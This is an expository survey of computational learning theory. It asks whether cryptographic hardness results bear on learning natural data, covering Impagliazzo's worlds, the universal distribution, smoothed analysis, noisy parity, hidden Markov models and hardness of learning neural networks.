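Goldberg and colleagues rank five general abilities that a bounded learner might have, and they call each one a "learning paradise". In order of decreasing strength, they are:

1. **Extrapolation:** predict how a sequence from any efficiently samplable source continues.
2. **Distribution learning:** see independent samples from any such source and output a program that produces nearly the same distribution.
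3. **Agnostic learning:** predict labels about as well as the best small circuit, even if no small circuit fits them exactly.
4. **PAC learning with queries:** predict labels that do follow a small circuit, with the right to ask for the labels of chosen inputs.
5. **Heuristic learning:** do slightly better than chance, on average over circuits that an efficient process picks.

Each of the five abilities implies the next one down. The weakest, heuristic learning, is impossible if one-way functions exist, so none of the five is possible in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. In Pessiland, heuristic learning follows from the argument of Blum, Furst and colleagues. The other four require success on every source or circuit within given bounds on size and time, and nobody has shown that they are possible in Pessiland. Hirahara and Nanashima's learners do comparable tasks for nearly all sources.

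All five exist in Heuristica, at least if its algorithms for NP problems give up on hard instances instead of answering wrongly. The proof uses data compression. Suppose 10,000 inputs are labeled by a circuit that can be described in 1,000 bits. Given the inputs, the circuit fully describes the labels, whereas random labels would need about 10,000 bits. An algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest fast program for a string can therefore distinguish the circuit's labels from random ones, and Yao's argument turns that test into a learner.

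In Heuristica such an estimator exists and works on every string, even though the definition of Heuristica guarantees success only on nearly all instances. This lets the learner handle every small circuit, while learners in Pessiland can miss a few.

Goldberg and colleagues add that the practical success of machine learning does not contradict cryptography. The paradises concern unrestricted small circuits, and nobody knows of a deployed learning method that is guaranteed to learn these, or of one that breaks a standard cryptographic assumption. So a model that writes fluent text is not evidence that we live in Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland.

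### What public-key encryption adds

One-way functions are enough to produce sources that no bounded learner can learn, so such sources don't require Cryptomania. Cryptomania's extra hardness appears in white-box learning, where the learner also receives the program that generates the examples. A pseudorandom function is no longer hard to learn in that setting, because the program contains its key.

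Public-key encryption remains an obstacle even when the learner receives the program that generates the examples. In Kearns and Valiant's decryption problem, Eve can already run that program, so receiving it does not help her find Alice's small decryption circuit.

One-way functions alone make a different white-box task hard. A program can pick a random x and print f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function. Being able to run the program doesn't let anyone efficiently predict x from f(x). But there may be no efficient predictor for the learner to find. Goldberg and colleagues list as open the closely related question of whether auxiliary-input one-way functions, a weaker relative of ordinary ones, already make it hard to learn small circuits in the white-box setting.

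A scientist with an accurate simulator is in a similar position to a white-box learner. In Cryptomania, inferring a hidden cause from an observation can be infeasible even with a perfect simulator, and even when a short rule for the inference exists. This does not establish whether any natural process behaves this way.

### From the worlds to natural data

To apply these results to text, images and measurements, we must first assume that the data are efficiently samplable, meaning that a fast randomized program could in principle imitate the physical events and human choices that produce them.

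If, in addition, one-way functions do not exist, a bounded learner with enough observations for the size of the hidden state can predict nearly every such source almost as well as an unbounded learner. The worst-case form of Hirahara and Nanashima's theorem covers every individual source whose hidden state is not computationally deep. There is therefore no cryptographic obstacle to learning natural data in Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland. Natural data may still be hard to learn there because observations are scarce or because the polynomial running times are impractically long.

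If one-way functions exist, there are sources that no bounded learner can learn, but English text and satellite images may not be among them. Showing that they are requires a further premise, such as that some hidden part of the source affects the data the way a key affects ciphertext. The definitions of Minicrypt and Cryptomania do not include this premise. Under the artifact view it is false, and under the embedding view it holds for part of the data.

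Suppose that an unlimited learner could predict a natural source from the available data, but every bounded learner fails on average over the source's hidden state. By the equivalence, one-way functions then exist, and the process that generates the data can be used to build one. If language is hard to learn in this sense, then the process that produces it is, in effect, a cryptographic device.

### Optiland

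Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity (2020) that we have many of the benefits we would expect if P equalled NP, while standard encryption remains unbroken. This combination seems to fit none of the five worlds. He argues that vision, translation and forecasting would become easy if P equalled NP, and phones already recognize their owners' faces, answer spoken questions and translate speech.

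Fortnow calls this situation *Optiland*, the "supposedly impossible counterpart" to Pessiland. Optiland seems to have both easy problems and cryptography, while Pessiland has hard problems but no cryptography. As a partial explanation, Fortnow suggests that models treat whatever they cannot compute as random, and illustrates this with a theorem about models trained on pseudorandom data.

Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *rethinking hueristica* (2024) that Optiland cannot be both Heuristica and Cryptomania. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, and Heuristica has none. Impagliazzo's definitions cover every NP problem and every efficient way of generating instances, while Optiland concerns the problems that people actually want to solve. A world with secure encryption is therefore Minicrypt or Cryptomania by definition, however well practical algorithms work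 there.

Optiland therefore describes experience so far, in which learning methods have succeeded on many useful tasks and attacks on standard ciphers have failed. To make it a sixth world, someone would have to define which instances "come up in practice" and state precisely in what sense they are easy. Fortnow notes that Impagliazzo's 1995 paper did not include a world where people solve many NP problems in practice even though those problems are not easy on average.

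## What "natural" could mean, and the case that hard sources are artifacts

Whether the theorems cover natural data depends on what counts as natural. The word has at least four meanings in this debate, and only some of them exclude the cipher source.

### Any efficiently samplable source

Under the broadest definition, every efficiently samplable source is natural. This definition comes from the study of average-case complexity, where researchers need to define which inputs an algorithm might realistically receive. Antunes and Fortnow (2005) write in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* that researchers usually equated simple distributions with efficiently computable ones. Ben-David and colleagues proposed the wider class of efficiently samplable distributions because the older definition may be too restrictive.

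If "natural" data means anything a computer can print in reasonable time, then the cipher source is natural and the theorems apply to natural data. But this conclusion follows easily because the definition is broad enough to include the output of programs that people wrote to defeat learners.

The older, narrower definition, which admits only efficiently computable distributions, still includes hard sources. For example, a source can label random inputs with a pseudorandom function under a fixed key. A predictor that contains the key is efficient and accurate, but a bounded learner cannot find it. The definition excludes only sources that have no good efficient predictor.

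### Sources that favour short programs

People who call natural data "simple" often mean that a short program could have produced them. The *universal distribution* makes this precise by giving each string x the probability

m(x) = 2^(−K(x))

where K(x) is again the length of the shortest program that prints x. A short program prints a million zeros, so that string has a fairly high probability. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so its probability is about 2^−1,000,000.

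Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that for any algorithm that always halts, the average running time under the universal distribution is as large as the worst-case running time, up to a constant factor. This distribution makes simple inputs more likely, so the result contradicts the hope that hard inputs are too contrived and complicated to affect average performance when simple inputs are favored.

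The proof relies on the fact that an algorithm's worst input has a short description. For an algorithm A, that description is "the first input of length n on which A takes longest". A program can find this input by running A on every input of length n. The universal distribution therefore gives this input at least a fixed share 1/c of the total probability of length-n inputs, where c does not depend on n. If A takes T(n) steps on it, A's average running time on inputs of length n is at least T(n)/c.

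For example, the sorting method Quicksort takes around 20 million steps on a randomly ordered list of a million items, ignoring constant factors, but simple versions take around a trillion on a list that is already sorted. Sorted lists are easy to describe, so they dominate the average under the universal distribution. Li and Vitanyi note that they are also common in practice, which makes the universal distribution more realistic here than the uniform one. They also show that NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time on average under the universal distribution unless P = NP.

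The theorem is about running time, but a preference for short programs does not rule out hard sources, for a similar reason. Suppose we choose a source by tossing coins to write its program. With some small probability, the first tosses write the program of a pseudorandom function and the later tosses supply its key. The key is uniformly random, so every bounded learner fails on the source. If the program without its key takes 5,000 bits, such sources have a total probability of about 2^−5,000, however long the key is.

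So no bounded learner can have a guarantee based on simplicity alone. But one failure in 2^5,000 sources would not matter in practice. Li and Vitanyi's theorem has the same weakness, because its constant can grow exponentially with the length of the program that describes the worst inputs. The theorem matters for Quicksort because "a sorted list" is a short description of a bad input. If an algorithm's failures take thousands of bits to describe, the theorem is compatible with excellent average performance at every practical size.

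K(x) also ignores running time, so the worst input may be one that no feasible process could find. Antunes and Fortnow study a version of the universal distribution that counts only programs with a polynomial time limit. They assume a bound on the size of circuits for certain hard problems, and show that every efficiently samplable source then has a polynomial time limit at which this distribution gives each string at least the source's probability divided by a polynomial. Conversely, some efficiently samplable source matches the time-limited distribution in the same sense. Under their assumption, favouring short programs that run in polynomial time therefore leads back to the broadest reading of "natural", which includes every efficiently samplable source.

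### Regularity conditions and actual corpora

A narrower reading of "natural" requires the source to meet a stated regularity condition. Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, illustrate this with points in a plane that form several roughly circular clusters. If the clusters are well separated, provably correct algorithms can find them and people can see them at a glance, but if they overlap heavily, there may be no better method than trying every possible grouping. A measure of the separation distinguishes the easy instances from the hard ones, and the learner can succeed without knowing its value.

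Other conditions limit how sharply labels may change between similar inputs, or require a little random noise in the data. Under such a condition, researchers can prove that a learner works, but it is often hard to check whether real data satisfy the condition. Theorists also choose these conditions partly because they make proofs possible, so the easy sources in the positive theorems may be artifacts too.

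Engineers usually use "natural data" to mean actual corpora, such as web text or a collection of photographs. The hardness theorems imply nothing about one fixed dataset, so to apply them we have to treat the corpus as a sample from some source, and nobody has specified that source.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) ran into this problem in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They asked why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and suggested that robust classifiers may exist but take too long to find. As evidence, they constructed a task with two groups of points in d-dimensional space. The groups differ only within a hidden subspace, and even there both match a bell curve in their averages, spreads and many higher statistics. A learner with unlimited computing power can find a robust classifier from a number of examples proportional to d. An algorithm that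 uses only statistical averages over the data, as most known learning methods do, needs exponentially many.

Bubeck and colleagues call a similar result for natural distributions the most important question for their thesis. They consider it particularly challenging "as the concept of a natural distribution is fuzzy", with no consensus on what a natural distribution of images should look like. A hardness proof needs a definition of the source. A definition broad enough to include ciphers makes the proof easy but uninformative, while a narrow one may leave out real photographs. Even with a good definition, someone would have to show that an algorithm for learning from photographs could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard.

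### The artifact argument

Without a definition of natural data, the artifact view has to rest on a less formal argument:

1. Each hardness proof shows only that some source is hard.
2. The source in the proof has a uniformly random secret and no usable low-order correlations, which are patterns that involve only a few symbols at a time. Such sources are rare where nothing is designed to hide.
3. Whether learning succeeds in a domain depends only on that domain's source.

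The conclusion is that the theorems give no reason to doubt that language, images or physical measurements can be learned.

The first premise is correct. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the hidden subspace with a generator whose output looks random to anyone who does not know the prime factors of a number N. Each choice of primes gives a different task, and they conclude that any efficient learner has close to chance accuracy on "some task in the family". The result does not apply to tasks outside the family. Hard tasks can be common within a family, since nearly every key of a pseudorandom function gives a function that is hard to learn.

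Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, respond to the same complaint about their own construction. They attach a digital signature to each example, so that an efficient attacker cannot make a small change without the classifier detecting it. They concede that a critic could call this "an ad hoc phenomenon". They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a classifier, and that the number of ways to tamper with a long input is exponentially large. Their construction shows that such protection is possible, but it does not show that ordinary images resemble signed ones, and they leave the case of image classification open.

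### Whether hard sources are rare

The second premise has some support. Daniely and colleagues assumed that certain random logic puzzles were hard, but researchers soon found an efficient algorithm for them. If experts looking for hard problems leave usable patterns in them, processes that nobody designed to hide patterns probably leave more.

But a source can be simple and still be hard to learn. Noisy parity needs only a hidden set of bits, a sum modulo 2 and some random errors, and theorists have proposed generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. Nature also has plenty of hidden random inputs, but we don't know how often natural processes mix them so thoroughly that no simple statistic reveals them.

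A source can also have strong low-order correlations and still contain a hard problem. Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate to their examples that reveals the label. A simple rule then classifies ordinary examples perfectly, but an efficient learner still cannot find a classifier that withstands small changes to the input. Similarly, text could be full of easy patterns and also contain stretches that no bounded learner can predict. A hard source may therefore lack low-order correlations only in its hard part.

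A more basic difficulty is that "rare" depends on a measure over sources, and there is no agreed one. If we choose uniformly among all functions from 256 bits to one bit, practically every choice is unlearnable, because the labels are independent coin tosses. If we choose programs by tossing coins, hard sources have a small fixed share. If we count the bytes that cross the internet, most are ciphertext. The relevant measure would be how often hard sources occur among the processes that people want to learn from and that nobody designed to hide anything. The two views disagree about that frequency, so the premise that hard sources are rare assumes much of what the argument is meant to show.

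### What past successes show

The third premise leaves out the learner, the amount of data and the measure of success, but it is right that a cipher's hardness has no effect on how hard English is to learn. This also limits the artifact view. If success depends on each domain's own source, fluent text from a language model is not evidence that a learner could predict turbulence or stock prices.

The commonly cited successes are also a biased sample. Language, images and speech became the standard examples because learning worked there. Suppose researchers try a hundred domains and make rapid progress in thirty. Those thirty attract funding, benchmarks and publicity, while most of the other seventy yield an unpublished failure or a modest result. A survey of the famous cases would then suggest that learning nearly always works. But the other seventy don't show that hard sources are common,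 since scarce data or weak methods could also explain the poor results.

The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the theorems alone give no reason to doubt that a particular domain can be learned. It doesn't justify confidence about a domain nobody has tested, which would require evidence about the domain itself. Two other problems that are hard in theory but often manageable in practice show what such evidence can look like.

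### Satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely check chip designs using programs that solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The same programs can fail on random formulas with fewer than a thousand variables.

Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, use 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three variables per constraint, to show that a hard problem can have mostly easy instances. Formulas with few constraints have many solutions, and those with many constraints clearly have none. They say that only a narrow range in between is hard. That is too optimistic if the solver has to prove its answer. A random formula with ten constraints per variable almost certainly has no solution, so a solver can safely guess "unsatisfiable", but nobody knows an efficient way to prove it for typical formulas of that density. The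 known efficient methods need the number of constraints to grow roughly as n^1.5, where n is the number of variables, and Feige's conjecture implies that no efficient method works for typical formulas with a constant number of constraints per variable.

Industrial formulas are easier for solvers because they describe circuits that engineers built from modules and already largely understood. Solvers cannot handle a formula that encodes an attack on a modern cipher, even though it has the same format. Both the artifact view and the embedding view allow easy and hard instances to share a format.

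The comparison with learning is limited because NP-completeness concerns the worst case and never implied that industrial formulas would be hard, while the hardness of pseudorandom functions covers nearly every key. The success of the solvers suggests that other sources may be easy to learn, but it gives no reason to expect the same of typical members of a cryptographic family.

### Protein folding and selection

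Protein folding is a closer comparison, because its easy instances come from nature. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. In simplified models, where the chain consists of two kinds of beads on a grid, finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard. Yet AlphaFold 2, a neural network DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them.

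Evolution explains part of this success. A protein that took years to fold would be useless to a cell, so natural selection has favoured sequences that fold quickly and reliably. The hardness result covers arbitrary sequences, of which natural proteins are a small and unusual subset.

However, fast folding alone is not enough to make proteins learnable. It suggests that some fast process maps each natural sequence to its shape, but pseudorandom functions are also fast to compute, and no computationally bounded learner can learn them. AlphaFold 2 also depends on patterns that come from shared ancestry. Related proteins tend to keep similar shapes while their sequences drift apart, and amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. The network compares each sequence with its known relatives, and its predictions tend to be less reliable when there are few of them. Its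 training data also included more than 100,000 measured structures.

Selection may act more directly in language, on learnability itself, whereas in proteins it acts on the speed of folding. Clark and Lappin's 2010 chapter contrasts codes, which people design to be as difficult as possible to decrypt, with natural languages, which "facilitate acquisition and transmission". A construction that children cannot pick up from the speech around them will not survive into the next generation. Clark and Lappin offer the contrast as a reason to distrust the code-breaking model of language learning, but they do not measure the effect of this selection.

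This kind of selection applies much more to grammar and common vocabulary than to the content of texts. Any child can learn the grammar of "the winning number was 48,213", but nothing has made the number predictable. Documents also report measurements, prices and the outcomes of long calculations, which come from sources that children never had to learn. In the case of images, evolution adapted eyes and brains to visual scenes, but it did not adapt most scenes to be easy to learn. Physical measurements have usually not been selected to be learnable, and learners have usually not been selected to predict them.

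### How children learn what automata theory calls hard

Language learning gave linguists a reason to ask whether hardness theorems apply to natural data. Kearns and Valiant's result covers even finite automata without loops, which can generate only finitely many sentences, yet children learn much richer grammars with limited time and computing power. Clark and Lappin called this an "apparent paradox" in 2013.

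They answer that a class can be hard to learn even if many of its members are easy. The theorem leaves open whether all but a few pathological automata are learnable, or whether automata are hard in general. PAC learning also requires success on every input distribution and supplies labelled examples, whereas children mostly hear unlabelled sentences from people who want them to understand. A learner that can ask a teacher questions can learn deterministic automata, which have exactly one next state for each symbol, in polynomial time. Nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states, remain hard to learn under cryptographic assumptions even with that help.

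Clark and Lappin made this point in a dispute about *linguistic nativism*, the view that children can learn language only because they have strong innate knowledge of which grammars are possible. Some nativists hold that a child only has to set a limited number of binary switches, called parameters. Thirty parameters would give about a billion grammars. Clark and Lappin reply that limiting the child to finitely many grammars does not by itself solve the problem, because the hardness proofs use finite families of this kind, in which n binary parameters define 2^n grammars. A nativist would also have to show that the child can find the right settings efficiently.

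They propose that human grammars belong to a subset that is learnable because its building blocks correspond to observable facts about sentences. In a *substitutable* language, for example, two expressions that can replace each other in one context can do so in every context. A learner that has seen "the cat slept" and "the dog slept" can then swap "cat" and "dog" everywhere. An efficient algorithm learns the context-free languages with this property from grammatical sentences alone.

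Real languages lack this property. "It was cold" and "it was raining" are both English, but "raining" cannot replace "cold" in "a cold day". Clark and Lappin accept that exact substitution is too strict and describe richer grammars with looser conditions, but they also call one of the most promising learnable classes "extremely limited". Clark (2017), in *Computational Learning of Syntax*, still judged that the issues around learnability had been poorly understood, partly because there were few simple learning algorithms. The positive theorems show how a grammar could escape the hardness results, but they do not establish that English does.

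Children's success in learning syntax is better evidence. If they are bounded learners, human syntax is not a hard source for them. But a learner with the answer built in can succeed on any source, just as a program that contains a cipher's key can decrypt. On a strongly nativist view, children are born with part of the answer, so their success does not show that a general-purpose learner could learn syntax from the same data. Any healthy child can learn whichever language is spoken nearby, so innate knowledge could cover only what languages have in common. Language models reduce the remaining doubt, since they start with no built-in grammar and still learn to write grammatical sentences, although they train on far more text than any child hears.

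## Smoothed analysis and well-behaved inputs

Unlike grammar, physical measurements were not selected to be learnable. But they contain random error, which would upset the exact balance that some hard problems depend on. Smoothed analysis is a mathematical way to check whether a little noise makes a hard problem easy.

### The simplex method

Linear programming means maximizing a linear quantity, such as profit, subject to linear limits, such as the hours and materials available. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region the limits allow, improving the quantity as it goes. It is fast in practice, but for almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, researchers have constructed problems on which the method takes exponentially many steps.

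Other researchers proved that the method is fast on average over random problems. This is weak evidence that it is fast on the problems businesses solve, because those look nothing like random ones. The mathematician Alan Edelman warned against thinking of a random matrix as a "typical" one.

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure between the worst case and the average. An adversary picks any input x of size n, and then every number in it receives independent bell-curve (Gaussian) noise. The smoothed running time is the expected time after the noise, for the adversary's best choice:

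T(n, σ) = max over x of E[time(x + σ‖x‖g)]

Here g is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, and ‖x‖ measures the size of the numbers in x. With σ = 0 this is the worst case, and when σ is so large that the noise is much bigger than x, it is the average case. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in n and 1/σ. They explain the name in a shorter paper, also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. If we plot running time against the input, the noise smooths the plot, and the smoothed running time is the highest point on the smoothed plot.

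Spielman and Teng expect algorithms that pass this test to work well because "most real-world problems are generated from data that is inherently noisy". Kalai and Teng (2008), in *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions*, qualify this by pointing out that the numbers in a linear program from nature or business are usually estimates, while those in one built to encode another computational problem are exact.

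### Perturbing the input distribution

Smoothed analysis can add noise to several parts of a learning problem, including the input distribution, the target function and the classifier the learner has to match. A theorem's guarantee depends heavily on which part receives the noise.

Kalai and Teng study learning decision trees when the input distribution is randomly perturbed. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a label. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that learns every small decision tree from uniformly random examples. In Kalai and Teng's setting, an adversary picks a tree and, for each input bit, the probability that it equals 1. Each probability then shifts by a random amount between −c and c, where c is a small constant such as 0.01. The learner receives correctly labeled examples whose bits are independent. With high probability over these random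 shifts, Kalai and Teng's algorithm learns the tree in polynomial time.

This result suggests that learning may be harder under the uniform distribution than under nearly all neighbouring distributions, even though theorists often assume uniform inputs to make a problem simpler.

Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng (2009), in *Learning and smoothed analysis*, used the same kind of noise for two harder tasks: learning DNF formulas, and agnostic learning, in which the learner must predict about as well as the best decision tree. Earlier algorithms for both tasks had to ask for the labels of inputs they chose. Under the definition in *Learning DNF Expressions from Fourier Spectrum* (2012), the learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ for every formula and every starting set of probabilities. An adversary can therefore choose both the formula and the starting probabilities, but only before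 the noise is added.

The algorithms treat the target as a polynomial, a weighted sum of products of input bits. A decision tree may depend heavily on a product of ten bits. With uniform inputs, the weights on all smaller products of those bits can be zero, so the learner can't use them to find the right ten. Kalai and Teng prove that with random probabilities, if a product has a large weight, every product of a subset of its bits almost certainly does too. A learner can therefore find the products with large weights by starting with single bits and adding one bit at a time.

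### A worked example with biased bits

Parity is an example. Let the input bits be independent, each taking the values 1 and −1 with mean μ, and let the label y be the product of k hidden bits. This is a parity because the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of those bits are −1. Gaussian elimination finds the hidden bits when every label is correct, but fails when some are wrong. A learner that looks for correlations does not need every label to be correct, so it is a candidate for noisy parity.

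Suppose x is one of the k hidden bits. Since x² = 1, the product xy equals the product of the other k − 1 bits, which has mean μ^(k−1). The mean of x is μ and the mean of y is μ^k. The covariance between the bit and the label is therefore

μ^(k−1) − μ · μ^k = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²)

A bit outside the hidden set has covariance zero. If μ = 0, so that the bits are fair coins, the hidden bits also have covariance zero whenever k is at least 2, so the learner cannot use covariance to tell them from the rest.

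If μ = 0.2, each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, and for k = 3 the covariance is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so with roughly 700 examples the error is about as large as the covariance. With 17,000 examples the error is about a fifth of the covariance, which is usually small enough to identify three hidden bits among 256. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the covariance halves and the learner needs four times as many examples.

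For k = 20, the covariance is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. To shrink the error to that size, the learner needs about 4 × 10²⁶ examples, which is more than any dataset contains.

The bias therefore lets this method learn only short parities efficiently. For μ = 0.2, the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^4.6 when k grows as log₂ n, which is polynomial, but it grows exponentially when k is a fixed share of n. Kalai and Teng note that their method also finds only products of O(log n) bits. Other methods could in principle do better, but no known polynomial-time method learns long noisy parities from bits with this bias.

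The size of the bias also matters. With μ = 0.02, the learner needs over six million examples, instead of 700, to reduce the error to the size of the signal for k = 3. Kalai and Teng expect learning to be as hard as with uniform bits if the probabilities are all within about 1/√n of one half, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. To make learning easier, the noise has to change the distribution as a whole a great deal, even if the change to each bit looks tiny.

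Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) extend the idea beyond bits in *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*. They study single-index models, in which the label depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction. For example, suppose the label is the square of that position. If the inputs are centred on zero, positive and negative positions cancel, and the label has no linear correlation with the input. If the centre moves slightly to one side, the label tends to rise towards that side, and the resulting correlation reveals the hidden direction. They prove that a small random shift makes any single-index model with Gaussian inputs as easy to learn as a linear function, and they prove a related result for functions of a few bits. They conclude that the high-complexity cases are rare.

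### Perturbing the classifier

In all these results the noise changes the data. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, which they first presented in 2024, leave the data alone and relax the goal. In ordinary agnostic learning, the learner must come within ε of the error of the best classifier f in some class. Here it must come within ε of

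opt_σ = the minimum over f of Pr[f(x + σz) ≠ y]

where z is fresh Gaussian noise. The learner sees the original inputs, but the classifier it has to match sees blurred ones. A classifier whose boundary winds precisely between the data points loses its advantage under the blur, so the learner no longer has to compete with it.

The guarantee covers classifiers that depend on only k directions in a d-dimensional space and have a boundary of limited area Γ, where area counts for less the farther it lies from the centre. The input distribution can be almost anything, provided that extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve. The number of examples is then

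d^(poly(kΓ/(σε)))

which is polynomial in d when the other quantities are fixed. If all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, the number becomes k^(poly(Γ/(σε))), which does not depend on d at all.

These distributions include discrete ones that proofs use to show that ordinary agnostic learning is hard. Long parities illustrate how both results can hold. Suppose the best classifier is a parity of 100 bits with values ±1, and σ = 0.5. The noise changes the sign of each bit with probability about 0.023. The blurred parity agrees with the true one with probability

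1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − 0.046)^100

or about 50.5%. The learner only has to match an error rate of 49.5%, which is close to what guessing achieves. The hard pattern is still in the data, but the learner no longer has to find it. For shorter parities the requirement is more demanding, and so is the cost. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use parities to show that any learner relying only on averages over the data needs a number of queries exponential in k or Γ, whichever is smaller.

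Bell-curve noise is unnatural for discrete data, because a bit plus a small random number is no longer a bit. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) replaces it with random bit flips. A halfspace is a linear classifier, which labels an input by which side of a flat surface it lies on. The paper gives the first efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces over bit strings in this smoothed sense, again provided extreme values are rare. For a fixed noise level and accuracy, the number of examples it needs is polynomial.

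### Hidden Markov models

Learning a *hidden Markov model* is a different kind of problem because the learner sees sequences without labels. In such a model, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, with probabilities given by a table called the transition matrix, and each state produces a visible symbol. Engineers have used these models to recognize speech, and biologists have used them to analyze DNA.

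Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, observe that a hidden Markov model with four states can generate examples of noisy parity. The state records the latest bit and whether the number of ones so far at positions in the hidden set is odd or even. At each step the model draws a fair random bit, outputs it and updates the state. At the end it outputs the recorded parity, flipped with some probability. Each run produces one labelled example, so an efficient learner for all four-state models would solve noisy parity.

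The transition matrices in this construction are *singular*, meaning their determinant is zero. The next state depends on the current odd-or-even record but not on the latest bit, so the four rows of the matrix form two identical pairs. Mossel and Roch give a polynomial-time learner for models in which every determinant is at least 1/n^c in absolute value, for some constant c, and no hidden state is too rare. The learner recovers the hidden probabilities from the joint frequencies of a few symbols at a time. This involves inverting a matrix, which is impossible if the determinant is zero.

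A transition matrix picked at random is nonsingular with probability one, so adding any continuous noise, however small, makes a singular matrix nonsingular. Mossel and Roch add two qualifications to the possible inference that the hard models are rare exceptions.

First, models close to a singular one are also hard in practice. Suppose we alter the model so that at each step, with probability 10⁻⁸, it stays where it is instead of following the parity rule. Its matrices are no longer singular, but a run of 100 steps follows the original model with probability about 0.999999. With probability 99%, 10,000 such runs contain no deviation, so a learner with that many runs cannot benefit from the difference. The polynomial in Mossel and Roch's guarantee grows accordingly as the determinants shrink.

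Second, many applications of hidden Markov models use different numbers of states at different steps, which makes many of the determinants exactly zero. Mossel and Roch say their hardness result may be more relevant to these applications. An event that has probability zero under random choice can therefore be common when people choose a model's structure.

### Networks that absorb the noise

Noise makes a problem easy only if hard instances are rare among their neighbours. In a cryptographic family, hard instances are common because nearly every key gives a function that is hard to learn. If we flip a few random bits of a cipher key, the new key usually gives a function that is just as hard to learn.

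The outcome is less obvious when the adversary has to write the secret into the weights of a neural network, which are ordinary real numbers. Previous work gave reason for optimism, because there are efficient algorithms for learning two-layer (depth-2) networks of ReLU units when the inputs are Gaussian and the weights have been given a small random perturbation. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

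Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, prove that this success does not extend to depth 3. The adversary chooses a network, Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ perturbs every weight, and the learner receives Gaussian inputs labeled by the perturbed network. No learner succeeds in time polynomial in the network's size and 1/τ. They also prove hardness at depth 2 when noise affects both weights and inputs. In that result, each of the d input coordinates is 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise, before Gaussian noise is added.

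Both results assume the existence of local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits. Specifically, they assume that for every exponent s, some local generator stretches n bits to n^s bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits with an advantage above one third.

In the proof for depth 3, the network stores the generator's seed in its weights. Each input encodes a choice of seed bits, and the network computes the corresponding output bit of the generator. A learner that could predict the network's outputs would therefore break the generator. Noise in the weights might corrupt the computation, so Daniely and colleagues design the network so that the input to each critical unit is either at most −1 or at least 2. They make the noise small enough that, with high probability, it changes these inputs by at most 1/2. The inputs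 then remain either at most −1/2 or at least 3/2, and each unit still switches correctly.

Gaussian inputs cause a second problem, because the network has to convert each real number into a bit by comparing it with a threshold, and it could convert numbers just above the threshold incorrectly. An extra part of the network detects these cases and sets the output to zero, so the person carrying out the reduction can still supply correct labels without knowing the seed.

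The noise in this proof shrinks polynomially as the network grows, and the weights can be as large as n³. The positive results for decision trees used noise of constant size. The theorem therefore does not rule out learners that succeed when the noise is a fixed fraction of the weights, but it does rule out a running time polynomial in 1/σ, the kind of guarantee that Spielman and Teng gave for the simplex method.

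*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different task, proving that a given network never violates a specification. Random noise in the weights does not make exact verification efficient, assuming that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve every NP problem. Smoothing also does not guarantee that the methods people use will work. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) shows that common heuristics for building decision trees can fail where the algorithm of Kalai and Teng has a guarantee.

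### Gaussian inputs and lattice problems

Gaussian inputs are about as well-behaved as inputs can be. Their distribution is smooth and symmetric, their coordinates are independent, and extreme values are rare. Halfspaces are among the simplest classifiers. If some halfspace fits the labels perfectly, an efficient learner can find a good one under any input distribution. The input distribution matters in the agnostic version, where even the best halfspace makes some errors.

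*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) first shows that when inputs can follow any distribution, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the best halfspace is wrong on a vanishing share of inputs. The result assumes that certain lattice problems, such as approximating the length of the shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, cannot be solved in subexponential time in the worst case.

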